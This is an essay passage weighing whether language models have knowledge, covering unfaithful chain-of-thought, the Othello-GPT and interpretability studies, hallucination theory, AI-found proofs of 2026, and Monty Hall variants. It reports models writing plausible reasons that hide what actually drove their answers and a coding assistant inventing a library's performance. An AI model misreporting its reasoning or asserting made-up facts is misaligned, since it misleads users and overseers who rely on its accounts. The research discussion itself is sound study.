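Reflective knowledge presumably also requires some grasp of what knowledge is, and in 2024 language models had a poor grasp of it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3 on 13,000 questions. In one task, a user states a belief, such as that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis, and then asks whether he or she holds it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. The models answered correctly 92.1%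 of the time when the belief was true but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the question attributed a false belief to someone else, they scored 80.7%. The models also did not consistently recognise that nobody can know something false.

Those scores are out of date, since newer models have replaced all fifteen. They would not have been evidence against animal knowledge anyway, because a dog can know where its owner is without having any concept of knowledge.

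### Whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and almost any model will give reasons when asked. If these texts accurately recorded how the model reached its answer, it would be harder to argue that models have no access to their reasons.

The reasons a model writes can affect its answer only if they come before it, because the model predicts each token from all the text so far. Reasons written afterward can at best describe correctly what caused the answer. Smolin and Wilder found signs that reasoning written first does have an effect. They let a model reason for a while, started several independent continuations from the same point, and measured the beliefs in each. The beliefs changed meaningfully over the course of the reasoning.

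But a model's written reasoning can influence its answer without mentioning everything else that did. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A), then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A), and they wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern in the examples. The experiment shows that stated reasoning can be unfaithful, but the models it used are now old, so it doesn't show how often this happens today.

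Even a correct report might not come from introspection. Suppose a model gives CYP3A4 as its reason for rejecting clarithromycin. It might have some direct access to the internal state that led to the rejection, or it might have inferred the reason from textbook pharmacology, as any pharmacist who read the conversation could. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes how a group of studies on introspection in models failed to separate these possibilities, and how researchers accounted for the distinction in later experiments after philosophers pointed it out.

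People, too, sometimes give reasons that were not what led them to their decisions. A cardiologist may refuse to combine the two drugs out of habit and cite the enzyme only when a student asks why. The enzyme is still a good reason, and the student can look it up. Likewise, a reader can often check whether a model's stated reason supports its answer without knowing how the network produced that answer.

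Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to rely on the model again. If a model chose the right antibiotic because it was listed first, and then wrote a sound pharmacological argument for it, the argument holds for this patient. But it is little evidence of what the model will do when the right antibiotic is listed third. Reflective knowledge requires awareness of how one actually forms beliefs, so giving a good argument that played no part in the choice is not reflective knowledge, whether a model or a cardiologist does it.

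### The charge of indifference to truth

Some critics argue more simply that models lack knowledge because truth plays no part in what they do. These critics borrow the technical term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose *On Bullshit* distinguishes it from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, like a student who tries to sound well read without having opened the book. Philosophers who apply the term to ChatGPT distinguish between a hard form, in which the speaker tries to mislead people about his or her purpose, and a soft form, which requires only indifference to truth and so could apply even to a system with no intentions.

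DeVilling traces the indifference to post-training. Human raters compare pairs of answers and tend to prefer the more complete and polished one, and they mark down refusals and admissions of doubt. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. DeVilling concludes that the process rewards the impression of reliability and that truth has no independent influence on it. The invented time in Tokyo is one of DeVilling's examples. In another, from November 2024, a user asked a coding assistant for a function that used a "hypothetical" Python library called FastJSON. The assistant supplied the code and added that the library was significantly faster than the standard one.

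This account of training is too strong. Raters can often tell that an answer is wrong and mark it down. Post-training also includes automatically scored tasks, where a polished wrong answer gets no reward. DeVilling's description fits best where raters cannot easily check the facts. The proposed remedy of rewarding justified confidence over fluency can also work only if training can make a model more responsive to the truth. So the fault lies in a particular way of rewarding models rather than in text prediction itself, which is the subject of premise 2.

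Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, partly accepts the charge that models bullshit, which in Fisher's sense means answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Models can do this, but with appropriate guardrails they need not, so the tendency depends on how the system is made, just as it varies among human speakers. By Fisher's definition, a system that composes a reply about simvastatin straight from its weights might be bullshitting, while one that first checks its draft against the official label has at least assessed whether the draft is true.

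Whether indifference to truth rules out knowledge again depends on how knowledge is defined. For Zagzebski, an intellectual virtue includes a motive to reach the truth, so a model without that motive could not know anything, however accurate it became. For a reliabilist the motive is irrelevant, since people know things by seeing them even though eyes have no concern for truth.

Even if the charge is correct, it is a weak reason to demand an expert's review. A sincere doctor with out-of-date training may need more checking than an indifferent system that is nearly always right. Someone deciding how closely to check a source needs to know how often it is wrong and on what kinds of question.

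## Whether predicting text can produce understanding

Many people defend premise 2 by arguing that a model only predicts text, so it cannot understand what the text is about, and without understanding it has no knowledge to pass on. This argument depends heavily on what they mean by understanding. Some mean a link between words and the things they stand for, while others mean a grasp of how things work that lets someone deal with a new case. A pharmacist has both. She has handled simvastatin tablets, and she can infer that another drug that blocks CYP3A4 will probably cause trouble too.

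### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set out the best-known version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

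The octopus manages small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it worked. The octopus cannot build one, since it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it may still fool A by praising the idea. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller add that its earlier replies made sense only because A read meaning into them.

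They define meaning as a relation between expressions, $E$, and the intentions, $I$, that speakers use them to convey:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as finding the intention behind it. That intention is usually about something outside language, such as a bear. A text corpus contains only expressions, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn how expressions relate to intentions.

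Current models would give A sensible advice about bears and sticks. That does not refute the argument, because they still learned only from text. They had much more of it, including a great deal about bear attacks, while the octopus had heard only two people chatting. The story persuades partly because the octopus fails in an emergency. If it could help with every new emergency, A would have no practical reason to care whether it understood what "bear" refers to, and its lack of understanding would not be a reason to check its advice.

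### Generation as a random walk

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, base their case on how a model generates text. They picture the vocabulary as points on a graph, with links weighted by the probability of moving from one token to another, so that sampling an answer is a random walk. The walk tends to stay among common phrases and familiar framings, which readers may mistake for a stable opinion. Developers can make the sampling more or less random, but no setting depends on whether the output is true. The model produces true and false sentences in the same way, so hallucinations should be expected.

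The three researchers then divide human judgement into seven stages, compare each with a stage of the model's processing, and find a "fault line" at each stage.

| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception, the body and social experience | Start from text and reconstruct meaning from symbols |
| Parsing | Use perception and concepts together to make sense of a situation | Cut text mechanically into tokens that carry little meaning |
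| Experience | Draw on remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Draw only on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Judge under the guidance of emotions, goals and values | Have no preferences or aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason with causal models and about what would have happened otherwise | Combine pieces of text by surface correlation, without causal explanations |
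| Metacognition | Monitor their uncertainty, detect errors and can suspend judgement | Have no such monitoring and must always produce an output |
| Value | Express identity and morality in judgements with real stakes | Predict tokens, without values or accountability |

One of their examples is "say that again and see what happens". Someone in the room hears a threat in the speaker's voice. A model given only the transcript may treat the words as neutral, although newer models are somewhat better at recognising tone from text.

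Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluating whether a claim is true, so the user feels they have an answer without having judged it. They distinguish this from automation bias, which presupposes a source that could in principle deserve trust. They also say that Epistemia does not depend on error rates and persists even when a system is accurate.

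This makes Epistemia a poor argument for premise 3. If the harm lies in accepting answers without evaluating them, even a cardiologist suffers it when approving a model's advice unread, and a patient can avoid it by checking the advice against the leaflet. Someone should evaluate the answers, but the diagnosis doesn't require that person to be an expert.

The seven fault lines also differ in how easy they are to test. Few people would dispute that a model has no childhood memories or career at stake. It is harder to test whether a model represents causes or registers its own uncertainty, because that depends on what happens inside the network.

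### What the walk leaves out

In Shannon's word-by-word experiment, each word depended only on the one before. A language model's probabilities depend on all the text so far. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) make this point in *Beyond Epistemia* to argue against the random-walk picture, and note that the probabilities come from representations the network builds up over many layers.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, possible contexts of 100 tokens. No training text could include more than a minute fraction of them, and no computer could store a table of what follows each one. The network therefore has to compute probabilities for contexts that were absent from its training text. Describing the output as a walk through the graph doesn't explain how the network computes them. The same description would fit a chess program that calculated twenty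 moves ahead and printed its choice one token at a time.

Kalai and colleagues also give little weight to the description of models as autocomplete, arguing that it is statistically no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

### Othello-GPT

Training rewards a network for good predictions but does not specify how it should make them. *Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello to show how much this can matter. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the whole position.

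The researchers trained a small GPT-style network, later known as Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games, each a list of the squares played. The network received no picture of the board and no rules, and the lists did not record which discs had changed colour. It learnt to predict legal moves almost without error. It did nearly as well on games with an opening that the researchers had removed from the training data, so it had not simply memorised games.

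To find out what the network had learnt, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a game. They trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time when the same method was used on an untrained network.

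A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations mid-game until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when that position could not arise in real play. The network was therefore using an internal model of the board, which it had learnt only from predicting moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the network recorded discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. A much simpler probe could read the board using those labels.

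Othello has a tiny world with exact rules, and experiments in other domains have given less support to the idea that prediction produces understanding. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its predictions contained roads that do not exist, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours. In 2025 Vafa and others trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces, it did not recover Newton's law of gravitation.

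Prediction can produce a model of the world, but it can also produce shortcuts that give the same answers on familiar cases. Testing only on familiar cases cannot distinguish the two. The argument from mechanism holds only if prediction always produces shortcuts, and Othello-GPT is a counterexample.

### Inside a commercial model

Researchers have since looked for similar structure in models in everyday use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, arrived at particular answers. They approximated the model with a network of "features", units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped how these features influenced one another. They then suppressed or strengthened some features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as the map predicted.

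In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas, which led it to answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had used an intermediate fact, that Dallas is in Texas, which appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

In a similar medical case, the prompt described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's answer was visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active, although the prompt did not name the condition. With those features suppressed, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

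Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models rely on surface correlations between words. Yet this prompt did not mention the diagnosis, pre-eclampsia, and the model's internal representation of it helped to cause the answer. The model may have only learnt to associate pre-eclampsia with visual disturbances, without grasping why the disease affects sight, but a doctor who has memorised the symptoms makes the same connection.

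The study is also relevant to metacognition. When the model was asked about a person, one group of features led it to decline to answer by default. Other features, active when the name was familiar, switched this default off. Asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, played, the model replied that it did not know. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a familiar name, it answered that he played chess. They think some hallucinations occur when a name activates these features but the model has little information about the person.

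A model therefore has something inside it that tracks what it knows, though this tracking can fail. In another 2025 study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a concept into models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That rate is too low to rely on, but it is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of self-monitoring.

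These studies cover selected cases. The tracing method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only part of what the network did. The studies show that a model can sometimes represent an unstated fact or register its own ignorance, but a doctor cannot use them to tell whether it has done either in a particular answer.

### Training on results

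Text prediction is also a poor description of post-training. Developers can have the model attempt a mathematics problem with a known answer many times and use a program to mark each attempt. They then adjust the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. After such training, the model's probabilities no longer estimate what a human author would write next.

In an early demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model only with automatic rewards for correct final answers and the right format, without showing it worked solutions at that stage. The model's score on a competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Critics replied that such training mostly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has, since a base model can often find the right answer given enough attempts. If they are right,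 pretraining on text had already given the model more ability than skeptics of pretraining accept.

Bender and Koller anticipated part of this when they discussed a system trained on all the Java code on a public site, including tests that state what a program should output for a given input. They accept that a learner able to interpret those tests could conceivably learn what Java means, because it would have partial grounding in addition to form. Running code and scoring the result gives a model much more grounding. The octopus argument is about systems trained on form alone, and most commercial models are no longer trained that way.

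Training on results has its own weakness, because it rewards whatever the scoring program accepts. A program can check whether a model names clarithromycin in a quiz about statin interactions. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a particular patient should pause the statin or take another antibiotic, so we can't assume progress in mathematics carries over to such decisions.

### A person in society and a model alone

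Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about Epistemia but reject the comparison behind it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a model considered without its search tools, the instructions it runs under, the people who read its answers or the organisations that decide how to use them. Much of the difference they find therefore comes from how they set up the comparison.

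The comparison also idealises people, who often reason from correlations, misjudge their own confidence and fail to suspend judgement when they should. According to Cabitza and Colombo, human knowledge is reliable largely because written records, replication, hostile reviewers and procedural checks compensate for these faults. The cardiologist in the simvastatin example has drug labels, pharmacists and hospital alerts to help catch mistakes. A fair comparison would either remove these safeguards or give the model similar ones.

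Cabitza and Colombo describe a language model as a machine that automates one phase of writing, the production of fluent and suitable text. They do not conclude that models understand, and they leave interpretation and responsibility to people and institutions. They compare models to telescopes and databases, which contribute to knowledge within practices that control how people use them, even though a telescope does not perceive and a database does not remember as a person does. They also compare token generation to the movement of a pen, because no description of the pen could show whether the legal argument written with it is sound.

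The comparison with a pen goes too far, because a pen has no influence on which argument the lawyer chooses, whereas the pre-eclampsia features changed what the model recommended. What happens inside a model can therefore be evidence about whether its answer is sound. Even if a model understands nothing, though, people can gain knowledge by using it, as they do with a telescope, provided that the arrangements around the model catch its errors.

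### What the theory of hallucination shows

Some critics treat hallucinations as proof that prediction excludes understanding. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues does not support them. It derives a minimum error rate from the attempt to fit a distribution of text, and that minimum would apply equally to a learner that understood everything it read. Someone who knows what a birthday is still cannot work out a stranger's birthday, because the date follows no pattern.

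The theorem implies the most errors for facts of this kind. Models rarely make spelling mistakes, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the regularity of spelling. Drug interactions fall in between. A model that has learned that clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4 and that this enzyme clears simvastatin can infer that combining the drugs is dangerous, even if it has seen few texts that mention both. A rare side effect with no known mechanism is more like a birthday, because the model can't infer it from other facts.

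The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats error-free texts from its training data. Pretraining trains a model to fit the distribution of language, and both of these models avoid errors by not fitting it. Post-training can make a model somewhat more like them, if the scoring allows it.

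Suppose that a test awards one point for a right answer, takes off three for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". A model with probability $c$ of being right can expect

$$c - 3(1 - c) = 4c - 3$$

points from answering. This is positive only if $c$ is above 75%, so a model trained on such a test would do best to stay silent when it is less sure. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual scoring, which has no such penalty, and compare it to exams that lead students to bluff. Nobody infers from a student's bluff in one answer that the student understands nothing in the others.

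An earlier theorem, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, shows even less about truth. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on it, explains that the theorem's framework has no separate notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents could have produced it. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even if that statement is a correct proof of a new theorem.

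### New mathematics in November 2026

Models now produce such proofs, which makes it possible to test the claim that they only recombine text. Two results from November 2026 are especially useful, because the people involved stated what they had done and what the AI had done. (The proof of the Riemann hypothesis dates from the same month.)

The first is a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed more than fifteen years before. It concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. As Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, state it, a polynomial $p$ of degree $d$ must have a variable whose influence is at least

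$$\mathrm{poly}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{d}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of its values. In other words, a polynomial of low degree that varies a good deal cannot spread the responsibility too thinly over its variables.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* why the conjecture matters for quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm queries its input $T$ times, a polynomial of degree at most $2T$ gives the probability that it answers yes. An ordinary computer can find the most influential bit of the input, read it, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter. It can then estimate the quantum algorithm's answer. So on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer queries than an ordinary computer needs.

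The proof came from Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup whose research system ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that David Turturean built the system, gave it the problem and checked the results. The system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that AI also produced the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Turturean reviewed the paper and took responsibility for its correctness. Blanc and colleagues, four specialists from MIT and Stanford, then worked to understand the proof and wrote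 an explanation of it with some help from Anthropic's public models. Aaronson does not know how much credit belongs to the startup's system and how much to the model.

The second result concerns minimum spanning trees. The task is to connect a set of towns by cable at the lowest total cost, given the cost of a cable between each pair that could have one. The best earlier method that used no random choices took time proportional to the size of the network multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly and stays below five for any network anyone could build. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solving a problem that had been open for decades.

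Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three experts who attribute the main ideas of their work entirely to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the AI's argument, then simplified and clarified it. The experts did the checking that premise 3 assigns to them, but the model supplied the ideas.

### Whether this is recombination

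Both results use earlier work. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof builds on research by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. But according to Root.cz, its key step is a new combinatorial inequality based on a special way of pairing strings of zeros and ones. Researchers with access to the same literature had worked on the conjecture for years without finding that step. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof eventually, but a result can be new without being beyond human ability.

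An earlier result shows the mixture of old and new more clearly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had proved that a non-sofic group exists. This is an algebraic structure that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate in a certain sense. According to Infostart's *Magyar matematikus munkáján alapszik az OpenAI tudományos áttörése* (2026), the proof relied on one theorem by the Hungarian mathematician Gábor Kun and another by Kun and Andreas Thom. Kun's theorem yields many separate pieces, but the theorem with Thom needs a single connected structure, so the AI devised a new method of pairing the pieces to make the second theorem apply.

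This is recombination if the word covers any new use of known results, but so is most human mathematics, so the claim that models "only recombine text" doesn't distinguish them from mathematicians. If recombination means rearranging arguments that people have already written, the claim is false, because nobody had written the step that joined the two theorems.

A proof can be original and still read as if its author did not understand it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's AI proved in the autumn of 2026. In messages Aaronson published in *Shtetl-Optimized* in October, Moshkovitz said the proof was built on "a completely new bizarre code", but complained that the paper was unreadable without AI help and often cited irrelevant work. When Moshkovitz asked Astra for a clear statement of one part, it assembled the statement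 from claims scattered across the paper. Ackoff would have judged understanding by the ability to find and correct errors, while a teacher might judge it by the clarity of an explanation, and a model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

These results are weaker evidence about medicine or law. A mathematical system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that passes a check, and companies announce the successes. A doctor can't test thousands of antibiotics on one patient. The octopus is also at the least disadvantage in mathematics, because people can't see or touch a polynomial either. A model can take account of a patient's muscle pain only if somebody mentions it, unprompted or in answer to a question from the model.

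## Judgement in context and the foresight of consequences

Some people accept that a model can work out a drug interaction, or even a proof, but still say it lacks judgement. They may mean that it can't see which features of a case matter, that it can't foresee what an action will cause, or that it doesn't care about the result or take responsibility for it. Suppose a doctor keeps the patient with pneumonia on clarithromycin and pauses the simvastatin. The doctor has to notice that the patient takes a statin, foresee that the patient may forget to restart it after the antibiotic, and care enough to arrange a reminder.

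Decision theory has a formula that covers noticing and foresight. If $c$ stands for the features of the case that the decision-maker takes into account, the expected value of an action $a$ is

$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a, c) \times U(o)$$

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes $o$, and $U(o)$ is how good each outcome would be for the patient. Someone who overlooks the statin leaves it out of $c$, and someone with poor foresight gets the probabilities wrong. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the person doing the sum cares about the patient or will have to explain a bad outcome.

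### Practical wisdom and reckoning

Aristotle called good judgement about what to do *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that it requires knowledge of particular cases as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make people healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is good for you. Aristotle adds that young people can excel at geometry but are not practically wise, because knowledge of particulars comes from experience, which takes time.

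Aristotle also separates practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has. A clever person with bad goals is a scoundrel, so practical wisdom requires good goals as well as cleverness. By this standard, a system that always found the best way to treat pneumonia might still be only clever.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction between reckoning and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). Reckoning is the kind of calculation at which computers excel, including recognising patterns in large amounts of data. Judgement, for Smith, is deliberation that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. A system with judgement would have to treat its representations as describing a real world that can prove them wrong, and care whether they were wrong.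 Smith took the point about caring from the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn. Smith doesn't claim that only human beings could have judgement, and thinks that people often fall short of it.

Aristotle and Smith both treat judgement as a single whole, but only some of its parts can be observed in performance. We can test whether a model notices what matters by changing one detail of a case and checking whether the answer changes as it should. We can test foresight by recording predictions and comparing them with what happens. A common measure, the Brier score, averages $(p - y)^2$ over many predictions, where $p$ is the predicted probability of an event and $y$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

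Predictions about the effects of actions are harder to score than weather forecasts. If the doctor pauses the statin, we find out what happens next, but not what would have happened to the same patient on a different antibiotic. Randomised trials get round this problem for groups of patients, but not for individuals.

Caring is harder still to test for, because a perfectly skilled but indifferent system would pass every test of conduct that a caring one would. Answering for a result depends on whether someone can demand an explanation and impose a penalty, not on how the system performs.

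### The post-apocalypse Monty Hall puzzle

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), the sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne devise a test of noticing that starts from the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a game show. A contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the probability of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3.

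Collins and Thorne made the players in their version the few survivors of an apocalypse. They put it to 20 models in late April 2025, and all 20 responses recommended that the contestant switch. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none addressed whether it might change what the prizes were worth. Claude's response mentioned limited resources but still included the claim that the maths remained the same.

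Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people, then asked them the new question. All ten usable answers raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat, and one ended, "It's about context, innit?" Six of the ten people would have kept the first box, and another person wanted to take the goat the host had just revealed.

A little algebra shows what the models missed. Let the goat be worth $g$ and the car $v$. Keeping the first box wins a goat with probability 2/3 and the car with probability 1/3, and switching reverses these figures, so the advantage of keeping it is

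$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}g + \tfrac{1}{3}v\right) - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}g + \tfrac{2}{3}v\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}(g - v)$$

The contestant should keep the box if the goat is worth more than the car. The models got the probabilities right but assumed that the car was worth more. Two of the people wrongly thought the odds were now 50:50, but they saw that the survivors might want the goat.

The human sample is too small and too filtered to support a precise comparison. Collins and Thorne received 14 replies and rejected four. Two of these disputed the original solution, and the other two gave an answer without an explanation, one of them just "yes". That "yes" may well have come from someone who missed the point about the goat, as the models did. Counting all the replies, we can say only that at least ten of the 14 people noticed it. The people also had a hint that the models lacked. They had just heard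 the solution to the original puzzle, so they would probably wonder why the new version added an apocalypse.

Six of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini, so they were not 20 independent tests. Someone who types a famous puzzle into a chatbot usually wants the famous answer, but none of the models mentioned the goat, which a good reply would at least have done.

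Collins and Thorne compare the result to "overshadowing", in which a model has been trained on so much text about the standard version of a question that it fails to account for a change to it. In one of their examples, the writer Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%, as if the question were Schrödinger's thought experiment. A model that suggests clarithromycin for pneumonia without accounting for the word "simvastatin" makes the same mistake.

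### Whether later models would pass

Collins and Thorne expected models to handle their puzzle within a year or two, as had happened with a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. A year or so later, models got this right. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to people discussing the glass doors online, which supplied text for the models to learn from, and not to better reasoning by the models.

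One of their own observations fits this explanation badly. Collins tried another version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, though probably nobody had written about that version. Collins and Thorne admit they don't know how. At least in mathematics, the new proofs of 2026 also contradict their claim that models fail as soon as a question has no precedent in writing. But they make an exception for fields with settled rules and procedures, where they think machines could contribute to research.

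If a current model passed the apocalypse puzzle, we could not tell which explanation was right, because both predict that it would. A fair test would need unpublished puzzles. Nobody seems to have published a retest of the original puzzle on newer models, so the result is evidence about the models of April 2025.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a related puzzle. The contestant wants one of the two sheep, because its billionaire owner will pay a great deal to get it back. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens at random one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one. This was certain to happen if the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, but had only a one-half chance if it hides the car. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, so the contestant should not switch.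 The puzzle states what the contestant wants, so it mainly tests calculation, whereas in the apocalypse puzzle the model has to infer that the contestant's wishes may have changed.

### Rating the credibility of news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, studied a more ordinary judgement, whether to trust a news site. They gave six models text from the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining the word. They compared the models' answers with ratings from NewsGuard, an organisation whose experts assess sites on editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy.

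The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third of them. The models misjudged reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that this reflects associations in the training text, where extremist language and misinformation often occur together, rather than a partisan preference.

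The models also did surprisingly well when given only an outlet's web address. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.78 this way and 0.86 with the homepage. Loru and colleagues see this as a sign that models may draw on what they learned about an outlet in training instead of evaluating its content.

Models may rely on an outlet's reputation, but people do too. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, writes that a person assessing a doubtful headline considers, among other things, whether the outlet has a history of careful reporting. He treats this as part of human judgement, so it is odd to count it against a model. Reputation does not help people or models when an outlet has changed hands since they last learnt about it.

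In a second experiment, Loru and colleagues recruited 50 volunteers in Rome with no training in assessing credibility. Each volunteer chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked through six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, and decided whether each site was reliable. A set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and the researchers could compare the two groups on 27 sites.

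The volunteers' verdicts bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The model identified every unreliable site, but it also rejected most sites, including 77% of those the volunteers trusted, and did poorly at recognising the ones NewsGuard rated reliable. Its success with unreliable sites is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, since a rater that called every site unreliable would do the same. The volunteers had only 15 to 20 minutes for the whole session.

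Both the volunteers and the model put factual accuracy first among the criteria. After that, the model gave high priority to whether a site discloses who owns and funds it, while the volunteers often put this last and cared more about emotional language and professional writing. The model was closer here to professional fact-checkers, who look into who is behind a site. Good writing is a poor guide to truth, especially now that a model can produce it.

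Loru and colleagues conclude that although the models agree with experts, they use a different process, based on associations between words rather than reasoning about context. Their evidence comes from ratings, keywords and rankings, so it bears only indirectly on what happens inside the models. It is better evidence about the models' results, which often matched the experts' on this task. Untrained people's results did not, which supports the claim in premise 3 that non-experts struggle to tell good sources from bad.

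### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Software is a harder test because a change that works today can cause trouble for years. Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, but maintainers, who may be volunteers or employees, decide which changes to merge. They may refuse a working change because it duplicates existing code or will be hard to maintain.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) turned this decision into a benchmark for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. A second version followed in October, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that models still struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes. More than 20 experienced open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task.

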